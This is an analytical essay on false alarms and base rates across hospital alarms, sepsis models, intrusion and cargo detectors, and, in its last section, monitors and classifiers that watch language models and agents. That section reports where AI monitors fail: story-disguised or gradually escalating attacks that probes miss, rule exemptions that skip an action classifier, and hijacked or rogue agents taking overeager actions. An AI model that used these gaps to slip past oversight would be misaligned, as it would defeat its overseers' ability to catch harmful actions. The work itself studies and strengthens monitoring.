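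| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: median response (minutes) | Intensive care: modelled response | Ward: median response | Ward: modelled response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

In intensive care, responses slowed steadily as the number of preceding alarms rose. On the ward, the median response time was shortest after 80 or more alarms, and only the longest waits became longer. A quarter of the alarms in that group went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with 18 minutes in the group with the fewest preceding alarms, but the 80-or-more group contained only 58 alarms.

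Alarm fatigue would explain this pattern, but so would several other things. A child with many alarms may be sicker, and the nurse may be busier. With so few nurses, Bonafide and colleagues could not adjust for workload or illness. A nurse who has checked on one child dozens of times without finding a problem also has good reason to expect the next alarm to be harmless, and may sensibly finish another task first. On video, this response to a low PPV would look the same as fatigue. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to vary the number of alarms at random and keep the patients' conditions similar.

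Other evidence is mixed. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found only one other study that related alarm numbers to response time. In that study, nurses on an adult ward took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to respond to those with the fewest, but the number of false alarms made no clear difference.

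In a larger video study at the Philadelphia hospital (CHOP), nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute, according to the hospital's own summary. They evidently had some way of telling which alarms mattered, perhaps from knowing the patient. The alarm messages in the first study gave nurses little help, since their phones showed the room number and the word "monitor" but no clinical details.

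Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025). Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones. Their response to high-severity alarms slowed by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, while their response to low-severity alarms slowed by one second for about every five. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to the most urgent alarms, though confirming an alarm doesn't mean they examined the patient.

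### Wider limits, delays and better evidence

Hospitals can reduce alarms by changing the threshold or by using better evidence. The simplest threshold change is to widen the limits. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* describes a study in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by 15% cut non-actionable alarms by 43%, reportedly without harming patients. Paine and colleagues found one randomized trial, in patients recovering from surgery. Lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61% but significantly increased episodes of true low oxygen. One likely reason is that an alarm at 90% prompts staff to act before oxygen falls further.

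A delay sets a threshold for how long a reading must stay past the limit before the alarm sounds. The same trial's data suggested that a 15-second delay would reduce alarms about as much as the lower limit did, but could also slow the detection of sudden, severe drops. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings* combined the two methods and found that moving from a 90% limit with a 15-second delay to an 88% limit with a 25-second delay cut alarms by 62%.

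If brief changes are mostly harmless and lasting ones are not, duration is also useful evidence, so a delay can raise discriminability. Drew and colleagues recorded 6,196 alarms triggered by the ST segment, a part of the ECG that shifts when heart muscle is short of blood. The clinical definition of such a shortage requires the shift to last at least a minute, but 91% of the alarms lasted less than that. In a 16-bed unit, a one-minute delay would have cut these alarms from about 200 a day to 17, removing only those that did not meet the definition, though each remaining alarm would come a minute later.

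An alarm that stops by itself may still have needed a nurse's response. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 67% of the lower-priority oxygen alarms ended without anyone silencing them. The records didn't show whether the babies had recovered unaided or a nurse had given them more oxygen. A hospital that counted all of these alarms as harmless could overstate the benefit of delaying alarms.

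Individual limits take into account what is normal for each patient. Suppose that patients' usual heart rates have a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute, that a stable patient's rate varies around its usual value with a standard deviation of 10, and that a dangerous change adds 40. With a common limit, both kinds of variation matter, and their combined standard deviation is about 18, so d′ is 40/18, or 2.2. With limits based on each patient's usual rate, d′ is 40/10, or 4. To catch 99% of dangerous changes, a common limit would set off alarms for 54% of harmless readings, compared with about 5% for individual limits.

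The gain from individual limits could be large because a few patients cause many of the alarms. In the oxygen analysis, 10% of patients accounted for more than half of all alarms at any setting. One patient in Drew's study had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, with an average heart rate of 130 to 135, at or just above the limit of 130. Over six days, the monitor gave 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm. Raising the limit to 150 would have removed most of the heart rate alarms. Someone has to set individual limits, though, and at the Philadelphia hospital a nurse needed a physician's order to change one.

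Drew and colleagues suggest that monitors report atrial fibrillation only when it starts and stops, which would have removed nearly all of the second group. Removing duplicates changes neither the threshold nor d′, because the software still detects the same episodes and reports each one fewer times.

Combining signals raises d′. The reviewers could judge 94% of the rhythm alarms from the seven ECG views alone, and in 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a single clean view showed that the heart was beating normally. That view was often not on the screen. The patient who produced 45% of the reviewed alarms had a strong signal in the seventh view, so software that used every view might have prevented many of them. But trained reviewers working after the event had more time than a monitor does, so their success doesn't show how well an algorithm would perform. Staff can also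 improve the evidence by setting monitors to recognize pacemakers, which had been done for only a third of the patients who had one.

### Did anyone count the missed events?

Some studies of alarm reduction measured patient safety, but they were usually too small to show whether patients were harmed. Paine and colleagues found eight studies of ways to reduce alarms, only four of which met their criteria for low risk of bias, which included measuring patient safety. The randomized trial found an increase in low oxygen. A study on a children's ward reported no missed cases of sudden deterioration. Another hospital had fewer emergency rescues and transfers to intensive care, but it had also started monitoring every patient, which may explain the improvement.

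Seventeen patients in Drew's five units had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month. To show with 95% confidence that new settings miss fewer than 1% of arrests, researchers would need about 300 arrests with none missed, which would take nearly 18 months to collect across all five units at that rate. A few months without harm after a single ward changes its limits therefore provide very little evidence about rare misses.

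*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, a randomized trial of a different kind of alarm, measured patient harm directly. These alarms sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Wards that used them less had a fall rate no worse than with usual use, within the trial's margin. The trial could not determine whether removing the alarms completely was equally safe.

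### Alerts for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that combines many items in a patient's record into a sepsis risk score. Critics of bedside monitors recommend combining information in this way, so the model's alerts should be better than the monitors' if the evidence it uses is good.

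Researchers at the University of Michigan, including Andrew Wong, published an independent test of the first version in 2021. They used about 38,500 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but detected only 33% of the sepsis cases, and its PPV was 12%. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* also cites these figures. The false-alarm rate (F) was about 0.17, so an alert only doubled the odds of sepsis, and the equivalent d′ is about 0.5. The imaginary system would have a PPV of 88% at the same base rate, so the model's low PPV was due much more to weak evidence than to the rarity of sepsis.

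The model also added little to what clinicians already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set each version's threshold to detect 60% of sepsis cases. The new version's PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Because the hit rate was the same, the improvement came from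 better discriminability.

The results varied widely between hospitals:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to detect 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| F | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but MetroHealth's PPV was higher because its F was about a quarter of Michigan's. Michigan's hospital is a referral centre with more complex patients, and seriously ill patients without sepsis probably look more like those who have it. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes the same pattern for the first version. A hospital also can't safely copy another's threshold, as the scores in the second row show.

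Even the 60% is somewhat high. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower H from 60% to about 42%. Some alerts may also have looked correct because they prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis.

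*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) avoided this last problem by testing the second version while it ran silently at three Massachusetts hospitals, without local tuning. Counting each hospitalization once, the study found an H of 62% and a PPV of 14.5%. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. When the study judged the scores hour by hour, on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, PPV fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

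Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting for eight hours after each alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts but leave PPV low. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same rule reduced the area under the ROC curve to 0.53, little better than guessing. They think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often set off early alerts, which then mute the ones closer to its onset. Their calculation counts a muted alert as no warning, though in practice the first alert might have led a doctor to keep watching the patient. Neither team tested whether the alerts saved lives.

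### How far the cockpit comparison holds

Hospital alarms involve the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. Nurses still answer the important alarms quickly, perhaps because they can check an alarm against the patient, just as air traffic controllers can check one against their radar display.

Nurses hear far more alarms than pilots do. A nurse with two patients at Drew's rate would hear about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift, while the UK estimate for urgent terrain warnings was one in about 38,000 flights. A designer can reasonably expect a pilot to treat each warning as an emergency, but a nurse who did the same would have no time for anything else. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports up to 152 alarms per child per day outside intensive care, with as few as 1% clinically important. Nurses have to decide which alarms to answer,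 and no fixed procedure like "pull up" applies to them all.

Responsibility is also less clear in a hospital than in a cockpit, where a warning reaches the two people who can act on it. A hospital alarm may sound in an empty room, at a central station and on a nurse's phone. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes nurses having to choose between patients whose alarms coincide. If each of three people within earshot independently has a 70% chance of responding, an alarm goes unanswered about 3% of the time. If each assumes that another will go, that share could be far higher.

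Hospital patients are also already ill, while most flights are safe. The patient with atrial fibrillation had an abnormal heart rhythm for six days, and the monitor correctly reported it thousands of times. The nurse needed to know whether the patient had become worse since the last check, and a single limit for all patients can't show that.

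## Intrusion detection and threat screening

An anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags departures from it. A hospital monitor whose limits follow one patient's usual heart rate is a simple example, and computer security teams use more elaborate ones to look for intruders. Anomaly detectors can catch a new kind of attack because they don't need a description of it. The main alternative, signature detection, compares activity with stored patterns of known attacks and has difficulty detecting new ones.

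### Unusual activity is mostly harmless

An anomaly detector finds unusual events, which are not always harmful. Suppose a network has 100,000 events a day. Two are attacks, and another 100 are unusual but harmless, such as an employee logging in from a hotel. A detector that flagged every unusual event and nothing else would give 102 alerts, for a PPV of about 2%. Measuring unusualness more precisely could not raise the PPV. If one of the attackers used a stolen password during office hours and looked normal, the detector would miss that attack and the PPV would fall to about 1%.

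An anomaly detector can't calculate a likelihood ratio, because it learns only how probable the evidence is in harmless cases. If one harmless event in 10,000 installs a printer and one in 10,000 copies the password file, the detector scores the two alike. If one attack in ten copies the password file and one in 10,000 installs a printer, the likelihood ratio is 1,000 for copying the file and 1 for installing the printer, but a designer can't use that difference without knowing something about attacks.

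In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested whether rarity helps to pick out the true alerts in eight collections of security alerts, two from each of three simulated networks and one each from a fourth and from a real company. They ranked the alerts by how rarely each type occurred and measured the area under the ROC curve. It averaged 0.48, slightly worse than a random order, and ranged from 0.02 to 0.99. In the collections with the worst results, the attack had set off thousands of alerts, so its alerts were the common ones. Seven of the eight collections lasted less than six days, a short time to learn which alerts are rare.

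### How low the false-alarm rate must be

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) contains the best-known calculation for intrusion detection. Its hypothetical site has a few dozen workstations and generates a million audit records (log entries) a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.00002. A detector with a perfect hit rate and an F of 0.00001 would have a PPV of 66%. Lowering H to a more realistic 0.7 would reduce the PPV to 58%.

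Axelsson believed that security officers would ignore a system if half its alerts were false. He had no experiments from computer security and relied on research in settings such as power stations and paper mills. His limit may be too strict, since the air traffic controllers in Wickens's field study kept responding although 47% of their alerts were false. But an F of 0.001 would be too high by almost any standard. One person might just manage to check the 100 false alerts a day at Axelsson's site, but the PPV would be about 2%.

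The best detectors he reviewed came close to his requirement. Several others, including both anomaly detectors from a 1993 study, had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, which implies a PPV between about 15% and 0.15%.

An F of 0.00001 with an H of 0.7 requires a d′ of about 4.8, just above the imaginary system's 4.65. If its threshold were raised to give the same F, the imaginary system would catch 65% of the intrusions and have a PPV of 57%.

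### Records, intrusions and attackers who adapt

Axelsson treated ten records as one event and admitted that he had "skirted" the question of the right unit. If the detector judges each record separately, the version with perfect detection gives 20 true alerts and 10 false ones a day. The PPV is still about 67%, but the 20 true alerts come from two intrusions. If each false alert needs its own investigation, only two of the 12 investigations will find an intruder.

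Separate records also give the detector ten chances to detect each intrusion. If its errors on those records were independent, an H of 0.11 per record would detect about 70% of intrusions. Under the normal model, the imaginary system could then raise its threshold until it gave a false alert only about once in 500 days. Real errors are not independent, because the ten records describe one person's actions, and a detector that misses one will often miss the rest.

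False alerts also come in clusters. In the company's data that Uetz and colleagues analysed, six detection rules generated all 15,060 alerts from 44 servers in under six days. Rewriting one badly chosen rule might remove thousands of false alerts.

The calculation also assumes that H stays fixed, but intruders can study a detector and change their methods. In a 1998 evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, the detectors' hit rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks. Suppose attackers have ten methods, and a detector catches nine of them 90% of the time and the tenth 10% of the time. A test that used all ten equally would measure an H of 0.82. Once attackers learn to use only the tenth, H falls to 0.1, and nine intrusions in ten go unnoticed. At Axelsson's site, with one false alert a day, PPV would drop from 62% to 17%.

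Attackers can also exploit a detector's learning and its false alerts. Axelsson warns that an intruder may gradually train an anomaly detector to classify the intrusion as normal activity. He also cites advice from 1948 that the best time to defeat an electronic alarm is during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. Uetz and colleagues suggest a modern version, where an attacker launches a noisy attack on a web server to draw attention away from a quieter one elsewhere.

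### Why ROC area misleads when attacks are rare

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue against choosing a detector by the area under its ROC curve. They modelled one detector on an entrant in the DARPA evaluation, which simulated a day with 43 intrusions in 660,000 network sessions. The table compares that detector, at its most lenient setting, with an invented one that has a larger area. The bottom row counts each miss as 500 false alerts, as in their main example.

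| | Modelled on DARPA entrant | Invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| F | 0.00015 | 0.05 |
| Area under ROC curve | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Intrusions caught, of 43 | 31 | 43 |
| False alerts per day | 99 | 33,000 |
| PPV | 24% | 0.1% |
| Total harm per day, in false alerts | 6,100 | 33,200 |

Without a detector, the 43 missed intrusions would do as much harm as 21,500 false alerts. A team that investigated every alert from the invented detector would therefore be worse off than a team without one, even though the area under the detector's ROC curve is 0.97. That area averages H over every F from 0 to 1, but a team that can check at most 660 false alerts a day can use only values of F below 0.001, which excludes 99.9% of the range.

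Ulvila and Gaffney propose comparing detectors by expected cost instead. If C is the cost of a miss, measured in false alerts, the expected cost per session is

min{C(1 − H)p, (1 − F)(1 − p)} + min{CHp, F(1 − p)}.

The left-hand term covers sessions without an alert, where the administrator can either accept the missed intrusions or investigate anyway. The right-hand term covers alerts, which the administrator can ignore or investigate. The formula uses the lower-cost choice in each case, so a detector never scores worse than no detector. The invented detector scores the same as no detector because ignoring its alerts costs less than investigating them.

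With C at 500, the administrator should follow the detector modelled on the DARPA entrant when the base rate is between about 7 in 100 million and 7 in 1,000. At lower base rates, the administrator should ignore its alerts, and at higher ones, treat every session as an intrusion.

Uetz and colleagues defend using the area under the ROC curve because security teams differ in how many alerts they can review, so a single cut-off would suit only some of them. That is a fair reason to use the area to compare ways of ranking alerts, but the area is a poor guide to how many of the reviewed alerts will be true. On one dataset of 9,186 alerts, their combined ranking had an area of 0.99. The top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of the 44 true alerts, but about 95% of the alerts in that tenth were false. The study left out a dataset with two attack alerts among 130,000 because its results would have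 been unstable.

### Detectors that pass their tests and fail their operators

Threat detectors for cargo and roadside bombs have the same problem. Cazares (2017) wrote *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* for managers who develop such systems for the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. Developers judge a system by H and F, while operators experience its PPV. In her hypothetical example, a cargo scanner examines 100 items that contain a threat and 10,000 that do not. It flags 90 of the threats and 500 of the harmless items, so H is 0.90 and F is 0.05. Those rates might well pass a test, but the scanner's PPV is 15%.

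Cazares collects newspaper accounts of how operators respond to alerts that bother them. In 1987, an Iraqi jet attacked a US warship off Bahrain, killing 37 sailors. Someone on board had turned off a threat detector's audible alarm because it beeped so often, and the radar operator was looking away when the display warned of the jet. At Los Angeles airport in 2006, controllers silenced a radar system after a false alert, and two days later a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet. These accounts show that silencing alerts can be dangerous, but not how often operators do it without harm.

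Cazares advises managers to set requirements for PPV and for the reliability of silence (NPV) as well as for H and F. For some detectors, F has no natural definition. A vehicle that searches a road for buried bombs doesn't examine separate items, so nobody can count the harmless ones. Ten false alerts in 10 kilometres give an F of 0.001 if the tester divides the road into one-metre sections, but 0.01 if the sections are ten metres long. For such detectors, she recommends counting false alerts per hour, per unit of area or per unit of distance.

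### Screening in two stages

Managers can still use a cheap, sensitive detector with a low PPV as the first stage of a tiered system, passing the cases it flags to a more specific detector. In Cazares's example, the cheap scanner sends 590 items to an expensive scanner, which flags 88 of the 90 threats among them and 20 of the 500 harmless items. The PPV rises to 81%, partly because the cheap scanner has raised the base rate from 1% to 15%. The expensive scanner also examines only 590 items instead of 10,100. The two scanners together catch 88% of the threats, since the expensive one can't recover the ten that the cheap one missed and misses two more itself.

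In terms of odds, the calculation is

1/100 × 0.90/0.05 × 0.978/0.04 = 4.4,

or 4.4 true alerts for each false one. The last fraction must describe how the expensive scanner performs on items that the cheap scanner has flagged. If an expensive scanner with an F of 0.04 examined all 10,000 harmless items, it would flag 400. If the two scanners' errors are independent, only 5% of those, or 20, are among the 500 that the cheap scanner sends on. But some harmless cargo, such as dense blocks of cheese, might look like explosives to both. The table keeps each scanner's overall H and F the same and changes only how many harmless items they both flag.

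| Harmless items that both scanners flag | Correlation between their false alerts | PPV after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 47% |
| 250 | 0.54 | 26% |
| 400 | 0.89 | 18% |

Even a weak correlation removes about half of the gain, and a strong one leaves the PPV close to the cheap scanner's 15%. Each scanner tested alone would give the same results in every row, so testers need to test the stages together. Designers can reduce the correlation by using different evidence at each stage, such as an X-ray followed by a chemical test.

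Correlated errors also limit the value of running two detectors side by side. Ulvila and Gaffney calculate that responding to an alert from either of two independent detectors, each like the DARPA entrant, would cut the expected cost by more than two-thirds. If the two made the same errors, the cost would not change.

### Alert volumes and automated triage

Large organizations send their security alerts to a security operations centre, where analysts decide which to investigate, a task known as triage. At the company that Uetz and colleagues studied, an attack they simulated caused 1,866 of the 15,060 alerts. The rest were false, about 2,300 a day from 44 servers and one of several detection systems. At five minutes each, checking these false alerts would take 190 hours of work a day.

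One remedy is to combine weak alerts. *I2C-GRPO* (2026) notes that many alerts reveal only one stage of a larger attack. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic might each be harmless, but all three on one computer in a day suggest an intruder. Uetz and colleagues scored each alert by several measures, including how many different rules fired on the same machine within about an hour. A weighted mix of five measures had an average area of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by the severity listed in the rules. The best version also uses later alerts, which delays the ranking by about half an hour. With earlier alerts only, the average fell to 0.75.

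Other systems close alerts automatically. According to *CORTEX* (2025), researchers have trained some of them to imitate analysts' past decisions, and reported that they greatly reduced analysts' work and missed few attacks. If the researchers also used those past decisions to identify misses, a system that dismissed an attack the analysts had wrongly dismissed would be scored as correct.

Large language models can search the logs around an alert before deciding whether to dismiss it. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five systems built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. Each system dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. One dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. It apparently treated an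 empty search as evidence that the alert was harmless.

The five systems' errors were also correlated. All five missed the same 26 attack alerts, whereas independent errors would have produced at most about nine shared misses. Two of the systems reviewed their own conclusions, like a second screening stage that uses the same evidence as the first. One review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

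Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which a separate agent challenges each proposed decision without seeing the reasoning behind it, and another agent makes the final judgment. The system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed about 230 alerts to analysts, about 12 of them false.

This test was easier than it looks because two web-server rules accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and never fired on harmless activity in the sample. A filter that passed on only those two rules' alerts would have kept 98% of the attack alerts and no false alarms, though its designer would have had to know which rules to choose.

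Attack alerts were also common, at 18% of the sample. In another benchmark, *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), 55 of the 135 alerts are true. Tsegai and colleagues say that only a negligible fraction of real alerts come from confirmed compromises. If their system kept the same hit and false-alarm rates where one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, about 8% of the alerts it passed to analysts would come from attacks.

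## Monitors that watch AI systems

Companies that run language models also monitor the models and the people who use them. Some monitors check users' requests for signs of misuse, such as asking for help with a weapon, and others check the model's answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can check that too. Agents are models that act through tools such as a command line or an email account, and their monitors check each action or the record of a whole session.

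Developers build these monitors in three main ways. They can train a classifier, usually a smaller model, on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. They can apply a probe, which is a simple formula, to the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Probes need almost no extra computation because the activations already exist. They can also give a general-purpose language model written instructions for judging a request or an action. When the result crosses a threshold, the system may block the answer or action, pause the session or send the case to a human reviewer.

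### Ten harmful sessions in ten million

Suppose a service handles ten million sessions a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001. The monitor's d′ is about 4.7, roughly the same as the imaginary collision warning's. Each day it produces an average of 9.5 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alert in 1,050 is true. At five minutes per alert, the service would need more than 100 full-time reviewers to find nine or ten harmful sessions a day.

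Suppose a slower, more careful monitor re-examines every alert and keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. About 8.6 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, so the PPV is about 8%. One person could review them in about nine hours. Together, the two stages detect 85.5% of harmful sessions.

That 8% assumes the two stages make independent errors, as do the figures for the two cargo scanners. If harmless sessions such as a novelist's questions about poisons triggered both stages, and the second stage kept 20% of the false alerts, 2,000 would remain and the PPV would be about 0.4%.

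Monitors often check an agent many times in one session. Suppose a monitor checks each step of a 1,000-step session with an F of 0.0001 per step. If the errors are independent, a harmless session has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alert. Ten million sessions would include about 950,000 with false alerts and ten that were harmful. To keep F at 0.001 for the whole session, the monitor would need an F of about one in a million per step. Testers would need about three million harmless steps without an alert to confirm that rate.

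### A misuse classifier on live traffic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version. Its developers followed the Neyman-Pearson rule by capping F on several sets of ordinary prompts and then choosing the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. On 5,000 conversations from live traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

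*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor that uses less compute. A probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a trained classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores then determines whether the system refuses. In a month-long shadow trial on live traffic from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. That is just under 1% of what the probe passed on, close to the share of false alerts kept in the example.

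The 0.05% includes both true and false alerts, so it is not enough to calculate the PPV. Up to half of the alerts could be true if one query in 4,000 were harmful, but at most one alert in 500 could be true if only one query in a million were harmful.

The researchers could not measure the hit rate (H) on real attacks, so they paid people to look for weaknesses. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found one technique that got detailed answers to most of the eight forbidden questions. This shows that weaknesses are hard to find, but an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

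Another of their tests comes closer to measuring H. They set a probe's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and ran the probe on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. About 1.4% of the attempts got a harmful answer without being flagged. If every attempt would have gotten a harmful answer without the probe, H was about 0.986.

### Probes for cyberattacks and hijacked agents

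Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold to minimize a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false-alarm rate F for ordinary prompts and 5 on the miss rate. By the cost rule, the ratio of 5 to 50 should equal pC_M/((1 − p)C_FA). Judging these weights therefore requires an estimate of the base rate, because they imply that a miss is as bad as about 100 false alerts if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and about 100,000 if one in a million is.

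The error rates of the probe they selected varied widely with the kind of prompt:

| Test prompts | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary coding requests | 0.7% flagged |
| Harmless: very long coding prompts | 1.2% flagged |
| Harmless: questions about cybersecurity | 6.7% flagged |
| Attacks: short requests | 8.6% missed |
| Attacks: conversations that turn harmful gradually | 26% missed |
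| Attacks: requests that a language model disguised in a story | 42% missed |

Other probe designs failed on long prompts. One averaged its scores over the whole prompt and missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long text, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Another used only the highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words). It missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, compared with 1.1% of short ones. Like the monitor that checks 1,000 steps, it had many chances to raise a false alarm.

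*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) set thresholds in advance for a false-alarm rate (F) of 5% or 10%. On two benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with the visible text had ROC areas of 0.957 and 0.935, but with F set at 5% they detected only 64% and 72% of the target cases, respectively.

Gao also used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text planted in emails or web pages can hijack an agent. One probe there had an ROC area of 0.92 but detected none of 38 unsafe cases at its 5% threshold. With so few cases, its true H could be as high as about 8%. Thresholds meant to give an F of 10% gave 19% to 20% on the test data. For another benchmark, Gao did not set a threshold because only 23 independent harmless cases were available for choosing one. By the rule for alert-free tests, a 10% limit on F requires about 30.

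### Monitors of agents' actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks users to approve its commands and file changes, and users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative, in which a language model checks actions that could do real damage. The model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it re-examines the same evidence and reasons step by step before deciding.

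| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On the real cases, the second stage kept about 89% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. At those rates, the PPV in the ten-million example would be under 2% instead of 8%. Using the same model and the same evidence for both stages probably makes their errors more alike.

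The 17% miss rate comes from nine missed cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they probably include few subtle ones.

A stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions gave much worse results. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the test, auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier because fixed rules exempted them. Such an exemption works like an inhibit. Another Claude model labeled the actions, with human checks. Ordinary instructions are probably clearer, so 81% is not a good estimate of the everyday miss rate either.

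OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, runs most actions in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate model that grants or refuses this approval. The model refused 0.9% of the requests that users had approved and caught 90% of a synthetic set of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions need approval and the model refuses seven, which is about 1% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions.

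### Balanced tests and rarer attacks

Attacks are usually far more common in test sets than they are likely to be in real use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven published evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases in the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

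They also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt from Meta that has a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves the user's goal. With a Llama 3.3 model, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of normal ones. The test set contained 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 normal ones, so about 97% of the alerts were true. If one session in 50 were hijacked, 9.6% of the alerts would be true.

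*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go rogue, gives a PPV of 60% for its best monitor. That figure is based on the share of rogue agents in its test set, 8.1%.

The table shows PPV recalculated for lower base rates. Nobody has measured the real base rates, so 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are only illustrations.

| Monitor | Test data | H | F | PPV in test | PPV at 1 in 1,000 | PPV at 1 in 10,000 |
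|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 85% hijacked | 0.90 | 0.173 | 97% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% hijacked | 0.88 | 0.038 | 99% | 2% | 0.2% |
| StepShield's language-model judge | 8% rogue | 0.95 | 0.056 | 60% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Codex reviewer | Synthetic dangers, real requests | 0.90 | 0.009 | – | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini probe | Short attacks, ordinary prompts | 0.91 | 0.007 | – | 12% | 1% |
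| Claude Code, both stages | 52 real dangers, real actions | 0.83 | 0.004 | – | 17% | 2% |
| Anthropic's weapons probe | Jailbreak attempts, WildChat | 0.99 | 0.001 | – | 50% | 9% |

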